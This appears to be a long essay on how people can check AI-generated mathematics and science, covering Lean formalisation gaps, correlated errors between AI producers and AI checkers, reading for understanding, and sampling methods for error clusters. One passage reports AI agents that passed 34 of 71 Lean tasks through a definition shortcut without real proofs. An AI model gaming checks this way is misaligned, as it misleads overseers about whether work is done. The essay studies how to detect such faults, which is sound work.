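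Bastounis and colleagues found a similar gap in one of the year's most prominent results, OpenAI's announced proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can break down in finite time. One lemma in the paper bounds the derivatives of a function using four further derivatives of another function, but the corresponding Lean theorem uses five, which makes it weaker. Elsewhere, the Lean code proves a different bound on a pressure term by a different method. They argue that the Lean code establishes the final theorem but that the written proof still needs ordinary refereeing. They do not claim that the paper is wrong.

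How serious this is depends on what the reader wants. Someone who only needs to know that the theorem is true can study the formal statement and the definitions it uses, which are usually far shorter than the proof, but a reader who wants to reuse the lemma with four derivatives cannot rely on the Lean code. Experts checking Lean-verified results could therefore spend most of their time on the statements and the lemmas that others have started to use.

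Machines can help with this comparison too. When Bastounis and colleagues asked GPT-6 Astra about each of the two passages, it described the mismatch in a little over three minutes. They still had to confirm both mismatches by hand, which they call delicate and very time-consuming. They had also told the model where to look, and finding mismatches across a whole formalisation is harder. Anthropic's recent Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, for example, has 13 million lines.

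### Errors that producer and checker share

In spring 2026 Meta announced that its AI had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean. The translation contained about 45,000 accepted declarations, and other AI systems did most of the checking that these meant what the books said. Lean users quickly disputed its accuracy. According to Bastounis and colleagues, one user examined a book for which Meta reported translating 56 percent of the target statements and concluded that none of the translations was accurate. These were comments in an online discussion, not a systematic audit, but people apparently had little trouble seeing errors that the AI checkers had missed.

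The main objection to machine screening is that language models may make the same mistakes, because they learn from much of the same text by similar methods. A second opinion is valuable if the second reader makes different mistakes. *Correlated errors in large language models* (Kim and colleagues, 2025), which Kuhle cites, compared more than 350 language models. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. On questions with four options, models that chose wrong answers at random would agree only a third of the time. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors, even when different companies had built them.

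The 60 percent figure applies only to questions that both models get wrong, and it doesn't show how often that happens. Two models that each fail on 10 percent of questions might both fail on 1 percent or on 8 percent. A screen's miss rate also depends on this overlap. A checker that solves the problem itself and compares answers will pass an error only when it fails on the same question and gives the same wrong answer.

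The table uses the same 10,000 findings and adds a second screen as accurate as the first. People read every finding that either screen flags. The screens make their mistakes independently, except for any blind spot they share.

| Screening arrangement | Findings flagged | Errors that pass | Of these, errors in the class of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One screen, blind to the class | 835 | 140 | 100 |
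| Two screens, both blind to it | 1,322 | 104 | 100 |
| Two screens, only the first blind to it | 1,412 | 14 | 10 |

If the second screen shares the first one's blind spot, it adds 487 findings to the reading list and stops only 36 more errors, compared with 126 if its blind spot is different. A team that knows how many screens it has, but not how their errors overlap, cannot tell which case applies.

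There is also some evidence that AI judges prefer AI writing. Laurito and colleagues (2025), in *AI–AI bias*, asked language models to choose between items described by a person and by a model, including scientific papers shown as abstracts. The models chose the item with the machine-written description more often than human judges did. A screen with this preference would be more lenient towards machine-produced findings, though preferring a style of writing is not the same as missing an error. Kuhle also cites a 2025 study by Russo and colleagues, who found that AI-assisted reviews raise papers' scores and chances of acceptance. That finding concerns who wrote the review, so it shows general leniency rather than a bias towards AI-written papers.

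### When shared errors become the consensus

Shared errors can also mislead people who ask an AI to summarise a literature. Kuhle, whose model of readers' choices appeared earlier, works out when this happens. He considers many papers on one yes-or-no question and a summary that reports the majority answer. A share s of the papers repeat one AI's answer. The rest are careful, and each is right with probability q, independently of the others.

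If the AI is right, the majority is right too. If the AI is wrong, only careful papers can be right, and they make up a share (1 − s)q of the literature. The summary is therefore correct only if

(1 − s)q > 1/2, or s < 1 − 1/(2q).

When careful papers are right 80 percent of the time, the threshold is reached when 37.5 percent of all papers repeat the AI's answer. Suppose the AI is wrong and 300 of 1,000 papers repeat its answer. Of the other 700, 560 are right and 140 are wrong, so right papers outnumber wrong ones by 560 to 440. If 400 papers repeat the AI's answer, only 480 are right and 520 are wrong. A summary of a large literature is almost always right below the threshold, but above it the summary is right only as often as the AI, and when it is wrong, everyone who relies on it makes the same mistake.

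AI review lowers the threshold. Kuhle assumes that an AI referee accepts every paper that agrees with its own answer but accepts a dissenting paper only with probability r. The threshold becomes

1 − 1/(q(1 + r)).

At q = 0.8 and r = 0.5, the threshold is about 0.17. In the example with 300 copies, the referee would accept only 280 of the 560 correct papers, and these would be outnumbered by the 440 wrong ones. At r = 0.25 the threshold reaches zero. If the referee rejects dissenting papers any more often than that, its error becomes the consensus even if no author used AI.

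Kuhle has no data on r, and a referee that checks arguments would treat a well-supported dissent differently from a poor one. The threshold also rises if some AI-written papers contain independent work. If only 60 percent of them adopt the AI's answer, and the others are as reliable as careful papers, the threshold at q = 0.8 without AI review is 0.625. Kuhle's model also assumes many papers on one question, while a typical machine-produced theorem appears once. It applies better to fields such as medicine, where readers combine many studies of the same treatment. Kuhle's remedy is to let summaries draw on preprints that no referee has filtered, which restores the threshold to 0.375 but can't raise it further.

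### Making screens harder to fool

Supporters of screening have three replies to the objection about shared errors. The first is to use checkers that differ from the producer and from one another. The last row of the table shows how much this can help, but Kim and colleagues' results suggest that using a model from another company adds less independence than one might hope. Eigner and colleagues recommend combining tools that work on different principles, such as a formal proof checker, exact algebra software and numerical calculation. They also want each tool to start from the original claim, because translating one tool's code for another would carry over any misreading of the claim. They admit that even independently written programs are known to fail in correlated ways, and no amount of agreement between the tools shows that they checked the claim the author meant.

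The second reply is to demand evidence that someone else can check. An AI reviewer that calls a lemma false should supply a counterexample, and one that doubts a data analysis should supply code that gives a different result. When a check passes, Eigner and colleagues change one assumption of the claim and run the check again. If it still passes when the altered claim should fail, the check was not using that assumption. Their full procedure also requires a person to decide what any ambiguous claim means, though they have demonstrated the procedure on only two claims.

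You and colleagues make the general argument for tools of this kind. They object to training AI reviewers to predict human scores, since a human score is often a guess by someone without time to check the work. In their model, reviewers verify a share v of papers and judge the others by appearances. The correlation between a paper's score and its true value is then

1/√(1 + (1 − v)²r),

where r is now the variance of the errors in judging by appearances divided by the variance of the papers' true value. If the two variances are equal and reviewers verify a quarter of the papers, the correlation is 0.8. The formula is too optimistic for the situation they describe. It treats each score as a blend of checking and guessing, but if reviewers fully check some papers and only guess at others, the term (1 − v)² should be (1 − v), and the correlation is about 0.76. The conclusion survives the correction: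 scores become more informative when tools let reviewers check more papers, while a tool that imitates their guesses leaves v unchanged.

Checkable evidence helps most with findings that a screen flags, because a person can confirm a counterexample much faster than they can study a proof. It helps less with findings that pass, because outside formal mathematics there is rarely compact evidence that a finding contains no errors.

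The third reply is that people should read a random sample of the findings that pass. If the screen in the example cannot detect one class of errors, a random 300 of the 9,165 findings it passes will contain between four and five errors on average, about three of them from that class. The sample has an 84 percent chance of containing at least two errors from that class, which may be enough for readers to notice it. Prediction-powered inference, the method described earlier for combining human and machine labels, can use the same readings to correct the screen's error rate.

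If the team takes the time for these readings from flagged findings, it gives up 300 readings that would have caught about 129 errors. In return, it catches four or five errors directly and, if it recognises the blind spot, perhaps all 100 in the class. So for a single collection, the exchange roughly breaks even at best. It is worthwhile when the same system goes on producing findings, because the team can add the newly discovered fault to what the screen looks for.

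Menzies and colleagues, who edit software engineering journals, imagine a similar system in an essay written as if from 2036. Automatic checks first reject papers that lack basic elements such as working code. A quick scoring team then sends the best papers to human reviewers and enters the rest in a lottery, with better odds for higher scores. If the journal recorded those odds, it could estimate the quality of all the papers in the lottery, but not of those the automatic checks had rejected. As Aletheia's 488 unread attempts illustrate, a screening plan should also give rejected findings a small chance of being read by a person.

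### Measuring how far errors are shared

Researchers can use measurements to address the disagreement about correlated errors. They need a set of findings known to be wrong, so they can count how many each checker misses and how many two checkers both miss. If each misses 10 percent and their errors are unrelated, both should miss about 1 percent. If both miss 6 percent, the second checker catches only 40 percent of the errors the first misses, rather than the 90 percent expected if their errors were unrelated.

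Wrong findings are harder to collect. Researchers can easily plant errors, but only of the kinds they think of, which may be the kinds that checkers already look for. Having experts read a random sample avoids this problem but takes a lot of their time. If 5 percent of findings are wrong, collecting 100 wrong ones takes about 2,000 readings, or roughly 3,100 expert days.

Starting with the Aletheia project's results would take less work, because people have already judged 137 solutions to be flawed after DeepMind's verifier passed them. If DeepMind supplied them all, researchers could test other companies' checkers on these solutions and on flawed solutions that no verifier had selected. If a checker passed far more of the 137 than of the others, either it shares some of the DeepMind verifier's weaknesses or those errors are hard for anyone to see. Timing human experts on both sets would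 help to separate the two explanations. With 137 solutions, a pass rate of 30 percent would have a margin of error of about 8 percentage points, which is precise enough to reveal a large overlap. Researchers could also include the 50 solutions that answered the wrong question, to test whether a new checker detects misreadings without being given the conventions.

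## The case for reading to understand rather than to check

Random sampling, expected loss, surprise and machine screening all help count or catch errors. If machines could do that work, people would need another reason to read. Once a formal checker such as Lean has certified a theorem, an expert who spends a day and a half confirming it adds little knowledge. The same time spent on a proof with a new idea might teach the expert a technique that works on other problems. People who favor reading to understand would therefore choose results for their ideas and leave error checking to machines.

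Reading to understand and reading to check can lead to opposite choices. Suppose a system produces two results. The first is a routine estimate, proved by an argument every specialist has seen, and 200 later results use it. The second is a theorem that settles a question by a method nobody has tried before. No other result depends on the theorem, and it has a Lean proof whose formal statement somebody has compared with the original claim. If the estimate has a 2 percent chance of being wrong, the theorem has a 0.1 percent chance, and each result an error would affect counts as one unit of damage, including the wrong result itself, then the expected loss is 0.02 × 201 ≈ 4 for the estimate and 0.001 for the theorem. A team trying to prevent damage would check the estimate, but a team trying to learn would study the theorem, because a specialist would learn little from working through the estimate.

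### Thurston's argument

William Thurston's essay *On proof and progress in mathematics* (1994) is the best-known statement of this view. Thurston, an American topologist, wrote it in reply to an article by Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn about speculation and rigour. He argued that mathematicians succeed by enabling people to think more clearly about mathematics, rather than by filling a quota of theorems.

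One of Thurston's examples is the four-colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough for any flat map. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it with a massive computer calculation, and the proof caused controversy. Thurston thought this was mainly because mathematicians, who knew the theorem was true, still wanted to understand why.

He also wrote that people are usually not very good at checking the formal correctness of a proof but are quite good at detecting weaknesses in it. He credited the reliability of mathematics mainly to people thinking critically about ideas. If he was right, reading to understand is also a way to find errors.

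Thurston's own example shows the limits of reading for understanding. He pointed out that experts came to believe Andrew Wiles's 1993 proof of Fermat's Last Theorem from its high-level ideas, long before anyone could check the details. They had judged the approach well but missed a serious gap, which a referee's detailed questions brought to light. Wiles and Richard Taylor repaired it in 1994.

Thurston's account of his early career is closer to the present situation. As a young man he proved major theorems about foliations, a topic in geometry, faster than he could write them up. Within a couple of years, other mathematicians were leaving the field and advising students to avoid it. Thurston thought the field still had good questions. He blamed the departures on his papers, which were hard to follow without background that few readers shared, and on a system that gave credit mainly for new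 theorems. This is one man's recollection, but it suggests that producing many correct results quickly can leave a field with fewer people who understand it.

### The view in 2026

The Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI), based at the Institute for Advanced Study, applied similar reasoning to AI companies on 29 September 2026. After OpenAI announced that it had many results but gave no details, AGMAI had asked mathematicians what responsible release would mean. More than 600 people replied, and a "clear plurality" supported the recommendations in AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026). A plurality may be less than a majority, and the people who replied may not be typical of mathematicians.

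AGMAI recommends that a company releasing mathematics nobody understands help pay for people to understand it. Existing nonprofit institutions would distribute the money, and mathematicians, not the company, would direct the work. Before release, the company should use its models to find and cite related ideas and rewrite each proof as a conventional paper. It should also supply formal proofs where possible. The group does not endorse the underlying practice and asks companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that other scientists cannot use.

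OpenAI said it drew on this advice for its October release a week later. Melissa Lee, a mathematician at Monash University, reports in Information Age (2026) that a senior colleague tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems. He found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away. This makes it difficult to select papers by their ideas, since an expert may have to decipher a paper to find out whether it contains any.

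Terence Tao's essay *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026) treats claims about AI's abilities as a conjecture with blanks to fill in for the field, cost, human supervision and success rate. *From Solvers to Research* reports his warning that, if AI becomes capable enough, people may produce proofs faster than the community can verify, explain and absorb them. At the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians, he described a further stage, in which a result enters the theory that the next generation learns. Plus (2026) reports that he called this stage the most valuable part of the process and the part AI tools are least able to optimise.

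In a lecture at Caltech on 9 October, Tao called blind optimisation of problem-solving "actively harmful" to mathematics, according to The Indian Express. He compared open problems to lighthouses, which guide explorers but are not their destination. Failed attempts and partial progress can be worth more than the solution. If so, people who study a machine's proof learn only part of what they would have learned by working on the problem themselves.

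Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) came out of a meeting of 32 mathematicians from universities, government and industry at Harvard on 22 and 23 October. It recommends that departments give credit for exposition in hiring and promotion, and it counts turning a verified AI proof of a significant result into readable mathematics as an important contribution. It also says the field will have to stop placing primary value on the first proof of a result, especially when AI tools can produce one with little work. These proposals address Thurston's complaint about credit. A young mathematician who spends three months explaining a machine's proof currently risks having little to show a hiring committee.

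Some who share Thurston's priorities would rather not have AI proofs at all. In *The crisis of AI-generated mathematics*, Weinreich (2026) argues for total opposition, partly because he thinks AI tools bypass human understanding. *AI Discovery in Combinatorics* (2026) also makes understanding a primary goal, but argues that a blanket ban is unrealistic and that mathematicians should turn AI discoveries into shared knowledge.

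### Nine mathematicians read one proof

In May 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved a conjecture Paul Erdős made in 1946 about how many pairs among n points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Erdős found arrangements with slightly more than n such pairs and conjectured that no arrangement could do much better. Specifically, he thought that for any fixed exponent above 1, the largest possible count would be less than n raised to that exponent once n was large enough.

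He arranged the points in a square grid, which works because some numbers are sums of two squares in several ways. For example, 65 is 1² + 8² and also 4² + 7², so a point well inside a large grid has 16 others at distance √65. Shrinking the grid by a factor of √65 makes those distances 1. Numbers with more prime factors of the right kind give each point more such neighbours.

The model replaced the number system behind the grid with larger ones. The number theorist Arul Shankar explains that Erdős used more and more primes in a fixed number system, whereas the model let the number system grow while keeping the primes fixed. The points form a high-dimensional lattice, and projecting part of it onto the plane gives the arrangement. This arrangement has at least n^(1+ε) unit distances for some fixed ε above zero, so the conjecture is false.

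Shankar and eight other mathematicians published a companion paper, *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026). They had the model's proof, which people at OpenAI had helped edit, and some also studied the record of the model's reasoning. Two OpenAI employees had asked one of the nine, Daniel Litt, to check the proof because he knew the relevant number theory.

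The group found the proof valid and rewrote it in a few pages. The model had used many primes and balanced their number against other quantities, but Will Sawin noticed that one prime was enough. The group also traced important ideas to earlier papers that the model's write-up had not properly cited. Their version gives an exponent of about 1 + 6 × 10⁻³⁸. Sawin soon improved the exponent to 1.014 (Senger, 2026, *An incomplete attack on the upper bound of the unit distance problem*).

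The reconstruction was incomplete. The companion paper relies on older theorems about towers of number fields without reproving them. *Beyond the Library* (2026) describes a 14,831-line Lean version of the disproof that also assumes two of these theorems. The nine could not tell why the model had used a slightly more awkward kind of tower than necessary. One of them, Timothy Gowers, wrote that he lacked the background in algebraic number theory to assess the proof in detail. Victor Wang thought people might have been less willing to check a somewhat longer argument.

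Thomas Bloom asked whether the proof had taught anyone something new about the problem, and gave a qualified yes. He thought it showed that number theory bears on such questions more than people had suspected, but that it introduced no powerful new geometric tools. Other mathematicians soon built on the proof, and a certificate of correctness alone would not have shown them how. OpenAI lists five follow-up papers, including one in which Bloom, Sawin and two others disprove the sum-product conjecture for real numbers.

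### Finding the ideas before reading

Readers who choose papers for their ideas need a way to recognise those papers in advance. In Live Science's *An Anthropic mathematician claims to have proven the Riemann hypothesis*, Kit Yates, a mathematical biologist at the University of Bath, gives an example of what to avoid. An AI could prove that squaring a multiple of two gives a multiple of four, that squaring a multiple of three gives a multiple of nine, and so on for larger numbers. Every proof would be correct, but a reader would learn nothing from those after the first. Yates would favour results that connect distant fields or supply a technique for other problems.

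In the companion paper, Gowers sketches a way to measure the difficulty of a proof by the hints an expert would need to reconstruct it. If the shortest useful set of hints takes k bits to write down, and the expert then needs time t, the difficulty is roughly

2^k + t.

The first term is there because an expert without the hints could try all 2^k possibilities. A surprising hint counts for more than its length. "Look for a counterexample" takes only one bit to write, but if experts gave the unit-distance conjecture a 5 percent chance of being false, that hint carried log₂(1/0.05) ≈ 4.3 bits of information. Gowers guessed that the full set of hints was still fairly short, though he said he was speculating wildly.

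As a rough way to select papers, a team could show specialists only the statement of each result and ask how they would prove it. If most of them could sketch a proof, they would probably learn little from the paper. If none could, the paper is a better candidate for study, though its proof might be a long calculation with no new idea.

Software may also help people choose which proofs to study, but obvious signs of a proof's ideas, such as the number of intermediate claims, can mislead. Mathematicians usually state an intermediate claim to mark a useful step. *Studying proof data with proof theory* (Aryal, 2026) compared 96 of OpenAI's formal projects with mathlib, Lean's main library. Forty percent of OpenAI's proofs were larger with their intermediate claims than without them, versus 13 percent of mathlib's. Many of the claims in OpenAI's proofs contributed nothing to the proof, so counting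 them would be a poor way to estimate how many ideas a proof contains.

### Eighteen reports on ten proofs

*A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) examines 18 reports on OpenAI's ten August results, along with the Lean files and later research. Sienicki and Sienicki organised the review project and contributed to it, so they are not independent of the reports they assess. They also used generative AI to help prepare the audit. They do not claim that anyone reconstructed all ten proofs, and they warn that the 18 reports should not be counted as 18 independent reviewers.

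After further examination, the reviewers had confirmed no errors in the main results. The largest doubt is about the chapter on Ehrhart's volume conjecture, which concerns how large certain convex shapes can be. One report recommended minor revision, and another recommended major revision because several analytic steps were too compressed for a reader to verify independently. A reviewer of the chapter on sphere packing recalculated the central constant, about 0.6044, but did not rederive every estimate. Three chapters had only one report each.

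In an early report on the chapter about quantum games, the reviewers mistakenly objected that a condition was the wrong way round. Software had dropped a bar over a symbol when extracting the text from a PDF, which turned the probability of failing into the probability of succeeding. The objection was reasonable for the altered formula, and the reviewers withdrew it after looking at the original.

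Later papers provided evidence that could not have come from the reports. Zhao Song claimed a stronger version of one result, on the difficulty of approximating the closest point in a lattice. If his theorem is right and uses the same assumptions, OpenAI's conclusion follows from it even if OpenAI's proof is flawed. Other mathematicians used the method from the chapter on non-sofic groups to construct new examples. None of these papers contains a line-by-line check of OpenAI's proofs, but people wrote them because they found something in the results to build on.

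The unit-distance group did more than the August reviewers to show how a proof works, and they also checked the argument thoroughly by rebuilding it. But the comparison is hardly fair, because the group had one short proof of a famous result and several of the best-qualified people in the world to read it. The August reviewers audited ten long proofs and listed the parts that still need checking, and the companion paper does not include such a list.

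### True theorems with broken proofs

People who want to leave correctness to machines have to account for cases in which a theorem is true but its written proof is wrong. Researchers found some recent examples when they translated proofs into Lean.

- The author of *An equidistribution conjecture for quotient-closed and submodule-closed subcategories* (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol to formalise his paper. The work revealed gaps in two cases that several independent AI reviews had missed. The model repaired them, but a later comparison showed that its formal version still assumed things the paper did not.
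- *GenLimitLib* (2026) reports a gap in a published proof by Charikar and Pabbaraju about generating languages. A short repair left both the theorem and its algorithm unchanged.
- *LeanMarathon* (2026) describes AI agents that found an unjustified step in a published proof on an Erdős–Graham problem. The proof assumed that a chosen point had a property it could lack. The agents weakened one lemma to allow for this and recovered the conclusion.

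Someone who only needs the theorems can ignore these repairs, but a reader learning the method from the original text might have learned a step that doesn't work. A Lean certificate doesn't show that the written argument is correct, so reading to understand still involves some checking.

### Slow, uneven and sometimes illusory

Thurston's essay contains some of the best evidence that understanding spreads slowly. He sent notes on his later work, on three-dimensional spaces, to about 1,200 people. Readers found them inspiring but told him that their seminars had spent three weeks working out a single section. At a workshop in 1980 he could explain parts of one proof to topologists in two minutes, while analysts needed an hour's lecture before they began to follow. Other parts were quick to explain to analysts but slow to explain to topologists. So when a few specialists understand a machine's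 proof, most mathematicians may be no better off than before.

Mathematicians also disagree about what they want from a proof. In their *Response to comments on "Theoretical mathematics"*, Jaffe and Quinn wrote that Thurston, a mathematician of extraordinary power, should be careful about extrapolating from his own experience to the needs of others. In *As Thurston Says*, Hanna and Larvor contrast his much-quoted essay with the very different views of equally distinguished mathematicians who work with computers. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* values proofs for both the certainty and the understanding they provide.

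People can also think they understand something when they don't. Lisa Messeri, an anthropologist, and Molly Crockett, a psychologist, warned in Nature in 2024 that AI tools could encourage such illusions among scientists, who might then produce more while understanding less. Their argument draws on earlier experiments rather than on tests of scientists using AI. In one set, published by Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil in 2002, people rated how well they understood everyday devices such as zips, then lowered their ratings after trying to explain them in detail. A smooth AI summary of a proof could easily produce the same overconfidence. Reconstructing the argument themselves, as the unit-distance group did, could help readers prevent this, but it takes much longer than reading a summary.

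For many users, understanding matters less than correctness. A hospital needs its dosing rule to be right, whether or not its doctors learn anything from the derivation, and an engineer needs the published load limit for a joint to be right. Understanding can help them recognise when a rule no longer applies, but it does not make up for a wrong number. Medicine and engineering also have no equivalent of the proof checker Lean that can certify a claim about patients or steel, so there is less reason to leave the checking to machines. And because people choose interesting findings for being unusual, the error rate among them is a poor guide to the error rate among the rest.

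### Does understanding help people find errors?

Supporters of reading for ideas can reply that someone who understands a method can recognise a whole class of errors in its use. The best evidence comes from chemistry, where Cheetham and Seshadri knew real crystals well enough to recognise GNoME's recurring fault and look for it across the full list.

*AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) gives another example, a Lean project in which 34 of 71 tasks passed by using a shortcut in a definition, without a real proof. Once a reader understands how the shortcut works, checking the other definitions for it should take far less time than studying the proofs. Understanding one fault can therefore help to expose many, though the example does not show that readers who look for interesting ideas are likely to find such faults.

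Some evidence is less favourable to reading for understanding. Experts who understood Wiles's approach did not notice the gap, and formalisation, not reading for ideas, exposed the gaps in the three recent proofs. A direct test would give two groups of experts equal time. One group would study a method closely, and the other would check separate proofs that use it. Both would then look for known errors in new proofs that use the method.

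Studying a method in depth would save the most checking time when a machine uses that method often. Suppose an expert needs ten days to master a method, and this cuts the time for checking each later proof from a day and a half to half a day. The expert recovers the ten days after ten proofs and comes out 90 days ahead after 100. If the method appears in only one proof, studying it is a poor way to find errors, and the reason to do it is what the expert can learn from the proof.

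## Do errors come singly or in clusters?

Suppose 500 of 10,000 findings are wrong and a team reads 300 at random. They will come across about 15 wrong findings, whether or not the errors are related. If they can identify what caused each error and search the remaining findings for the same fault, the total number they expose depends heavily on how the errors cluster. In the table, the 500 errors fall into classes of equal size, and once a reader finds one error in a class, a search finds the rest.

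| Errors in each class | Number of classes | Classes the readers encounter | Errors exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 15 | 15 |
| 5 | 100 | 14 | 71 |
| 50 | 10 | 8 | 391 |
| 500 | 1 | 1 | 500 |

If machine output resembles the bottom rows, random reading corrects much of what people with other views expect targeted reading to correct, but it corrects almost nothing if the output resembles the top row.

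### Rare classes in a random sample

A uniform sample works well for common errors. A fault that affects 5 percent of findings will appear about 15 times in 300 readings, enough for readers to recognise it and estimate how common it is.

If a fault affects one finding in 10,000, the chance that 300 random readings include an example is 1 − 0.9999^300, or about 3 percent. Reaching a 95 percent chance takes about 30,000 readings. A collection of ten million findings would contain about 1,000 with this fault, and a team that read 300 would probably see none of them.

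A sample with no errors doesn't rule out rare classes of error. By the rule of three, finding no errors in 300 readings puts the upper limit on the total error rate at about 1 percent. A hundred separate classes that each affect one finding in 10,000 would fit within that limit.

### Readings that come in groups

A referee who has learned the method of one proof can check similar proofs quickly, so a team may prefer to sample 30 groups of ten related findings instead of 300 separate ones. But related findings tend to be right or wrong together, so checking the tenth finding in a group adds less information than checking the first.

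Survey statisticians measure this loss with the *design effect*, a term from Leslie Kish's 1965 textbook *Survey Sampling*. For groups of m findings it is

1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where ρ is the correlation between errors in the same group. When errors are rare, ρ is roughly the chance that a second finding in a group is wrong, given that the first one is. With groups of ten and ρ = 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5. The 300 readings are then worth only 300/5.5, or about 55 independent ones. If all 300 are clean, the upper limit on the error rate is about 5.5 percent instead of 1 percent. With ρ = 0 the readings would keep their full value, and with ρ = 1 they would be worth 30.

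The formula applies only when a team draws findings in groups. If the team draws 300 findings one at a time from the full list, all 300 count, even if the errors in the collection are heavily clustered.

Reading in groups can still be worthwhile if it saves enough time. Suppose the first proof in a group takes a day and a half and each of the other nine takes a quarter of a day. Thirty groups then take about 112 days, enough time to read 75 unrelated proofs. Groups give the better estimate when ρ is below one third, because the 300 readings then give more information than 75 independent ones. A sample with no detected errors contains no information about ρ, so the team has to estimate it from earlier errors or assume a cautious value.

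### Looking where errors gather

*Stratified sampling* can make a rare class of errors much easier to find. The team divides the list by something that might affect errors, such as the proof method, data source or model version, and reads a set number of findings from each part. Suppose ten of 100,000 findings have errors with the same cause, and all ten are among the 200 that used an unusual piece of software. If the team reads 50 of those 200 at random, there is a 95 percent chance that the sample includes at least one of the errors. The team would need to read about 26,000 findings drawn from the whole list to have the same chance.

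This works only if someone recorded which software produced each finding and thought to divide the list that way. A team that read 50 findings from each of 200 programs would have to read 10,000 in all. The team can use the inclusion probabilities described earlier to correct the overall error rate for reading a larger share of some programs' findings than of others'.

*Adaptive cluster sampling*, which Steven Thompson published in 1990, requires less advance knowledge of where the errors are. It was designed for surveys of things like rare animals and plants that live in groups. A surveyor searches random plots and, after finding something in one, also searches the neighbouring plots, continuing outward until the neighbours are empty. For proofs, the neighbours of a wrong finding could be other findings that use the same lemma.

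In the running example of 1,000 theorems, 30 proofs misapply one lemma. A random sample of 100 contains about three of them. Multiplying the number found by ten gives an estimate for the whole collection, but this typically misses the true figure of 30 by about 16. If the team checks every proof that uses the lemma after finding one misapplication, it finds all 30. It can't simply report 30, because it would have reported none if the first sample had missed the class. Thompson's method divides by the chance of finding the class at all, which is 96 percent here:

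30/0.96 ≈ 31.

The typical miss falls from about 16 to about 6, but the team has to check about 90 more proofs. It only has to check how each one uses the lemma.

Machine-learning researchers have a related technique called *slice discovery*, in which software searches for groups of examples on which a model does badly. In 2020, Oakden-Rayner and colleagues showed that a system for detecting collapsed lungs on chest X-rays did much worse on patients without a chest drain, the tube doctors use to treat the condition. These untreated patients most needed a diagnosis, but the system's poor performance on them was not visible in its average score.

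Automatic methods for finding clusters of errors are still unreliable. In 2022, Eyuboglu and colleagues tested one called Domino on 1,235 cases in which they already knew the weak group, and it identified that group in 36 percent of them. Such methods also need many labelled errors. A team that found 15 wrong proofs in 300 readings would have too few to divide into groups with much confidence.

### Estimating what readers have not seen

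Readers can also estimate how likely they are to encounter a new kind of error. I. J. Good published the method in 1953 and credited its central idea to Alan Turing. Suppose a team reads 300 randomly chosen findings, sorts the errors by type and sees six types exactly once each. The *Good–Turing estimate* of the chance that the next reading shows a new type is

6/300 = 2 percent.

If we set aside one of the 300 readings, its error type will be missing from the other 299 only if it occurred once in the whole sample. Six of the 300 readings meet that condition. The next reading should resemble the one set aside, so its chance of showing a new error type should be about 6 in 300.

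If six types of error each appeared exactly once in 300 readings from a collection of 10,000, this suggests that almost 200 of the unread findings contain types not yet seen. These errors probably don't all belong to one type, because a type that affected 2 percent of findings would have only about a 1 in 430 chance of being missed in 300 readings. A formula by the statistician Anne Chao gives a rough minimum for the number of missing types. If two other types appeared exactly twice, the minimum is 6²/(2 × 2), or nine.

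These estimates are loose, because a count of six could easily have been three or ten, which would put the chance of a new type at 1 or 3 percent. They also depend on how finely the readers sort errors. The estimate rises if they call every slip a separate type and falls if they group all algebraic slips together, so the team should decide on its categories before counting.

### Three clusters in human science

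In 2016 Anders Eklund, Thomas Nichols and Hans Knutsson tested the three most common software packages for analysing brain scans. They divided scans of 499 healthy people at rest into random groups and used the software to look for differences between the groups. There should have been none, so a method with a stated false-positive rate of 5 percent should have reported a difference in about 5 percent of analyses. One widely used method, which tests whether an active region is too large to be a coincidence, reported one in up to 70 percent. The main cause was a wrong assumption about how signals at nearby points in the brain are related. One package also had a bug that had gone unnoticed for 15 years.

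The paper first said that the results cast doubt on about 40,000 studies. The authors later withdrew that figure, and Nichols estimated that about 3,500 papers were seriously affected. Even in those papers, a strong effect could survive a corrected analysis.

Spreadsheet software has altered gene names in many papers. In 2004 Barry Zeeberg and colleagues reported that Microsoft Excel had converted some gene names in their own data, such as DEC1, into dates. In 2016 Mark Ziemann and colleagues automatically searched spreadsheets attached to 3,597 papers with gene lists and confirmed altered names in 704 of the papers, about one in five. A follow-up in 2021 found the error in 31 percent of a larger set of papers. By then the committee that names human genes had begun renaming genes whose names were vulnerable to the error.

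The third case concerns human cells that laboratories grow for experiments. In the 1960s the geneticist Stanley Gartler found that 18 supposedly separate cell lines all carried the same variants of certain enzymes. One variant was almost unknown outside people of African descent, although several of the lines were thought to come from white donors. He concluded that HeLa cells, which came from a Black patient named Henrietta Lacks, had contaminated and overgrown the others. In 2017 Serge Horbach and Willem Halffman found 32,755 papers that had used cell lines known to be misidentified.

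Eklund and colleagues found one of these faults by giving software a problem with a known answer, Zeeberg's team found another by noticing strange values in a table, and Gartler found a third by running a laboratory test. Nobody found them by following a paper's argument closely. A team that studies machine output could copy Eklund's approach by asking a model to prove statements known to be false and examining the "proofs" it returns.

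These cases show that large clusters exist but not how common they are, because a fault that affects thousands of papers becomes famous, while people either never notice an isolated slip or correct it in a footnote.

### One sign error, three manuscripts

The clearest recent cluster of errors in machine-written mathematics is in OpenAI's October release, from which three papers with a sign error were withdrawn. One of them, which Retraction Watch links to, claimed to prove a special case of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry. According to the newsletter thezvi, all three came from the part of the release without Lean proofs.

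The model made this sign error in one paper, and the error carried over to two others that relied on a construction from it. This made it harder to catch by random reading than a lemma misapplied separately in three papers. Someone who picked 100 of the 722 manuscripts at random would have had a 36 percent chance of opening at least one of the three affected papers, but only a 14 percent chance of opening the one that contained the sign error. A referee who read a dependent paper and trusted the construction it cited might have found nothing wrong. With errors of this kind, it matters a great deal which affected paper someone reads, and the dependency counts described earlier are a good guide for choosing.

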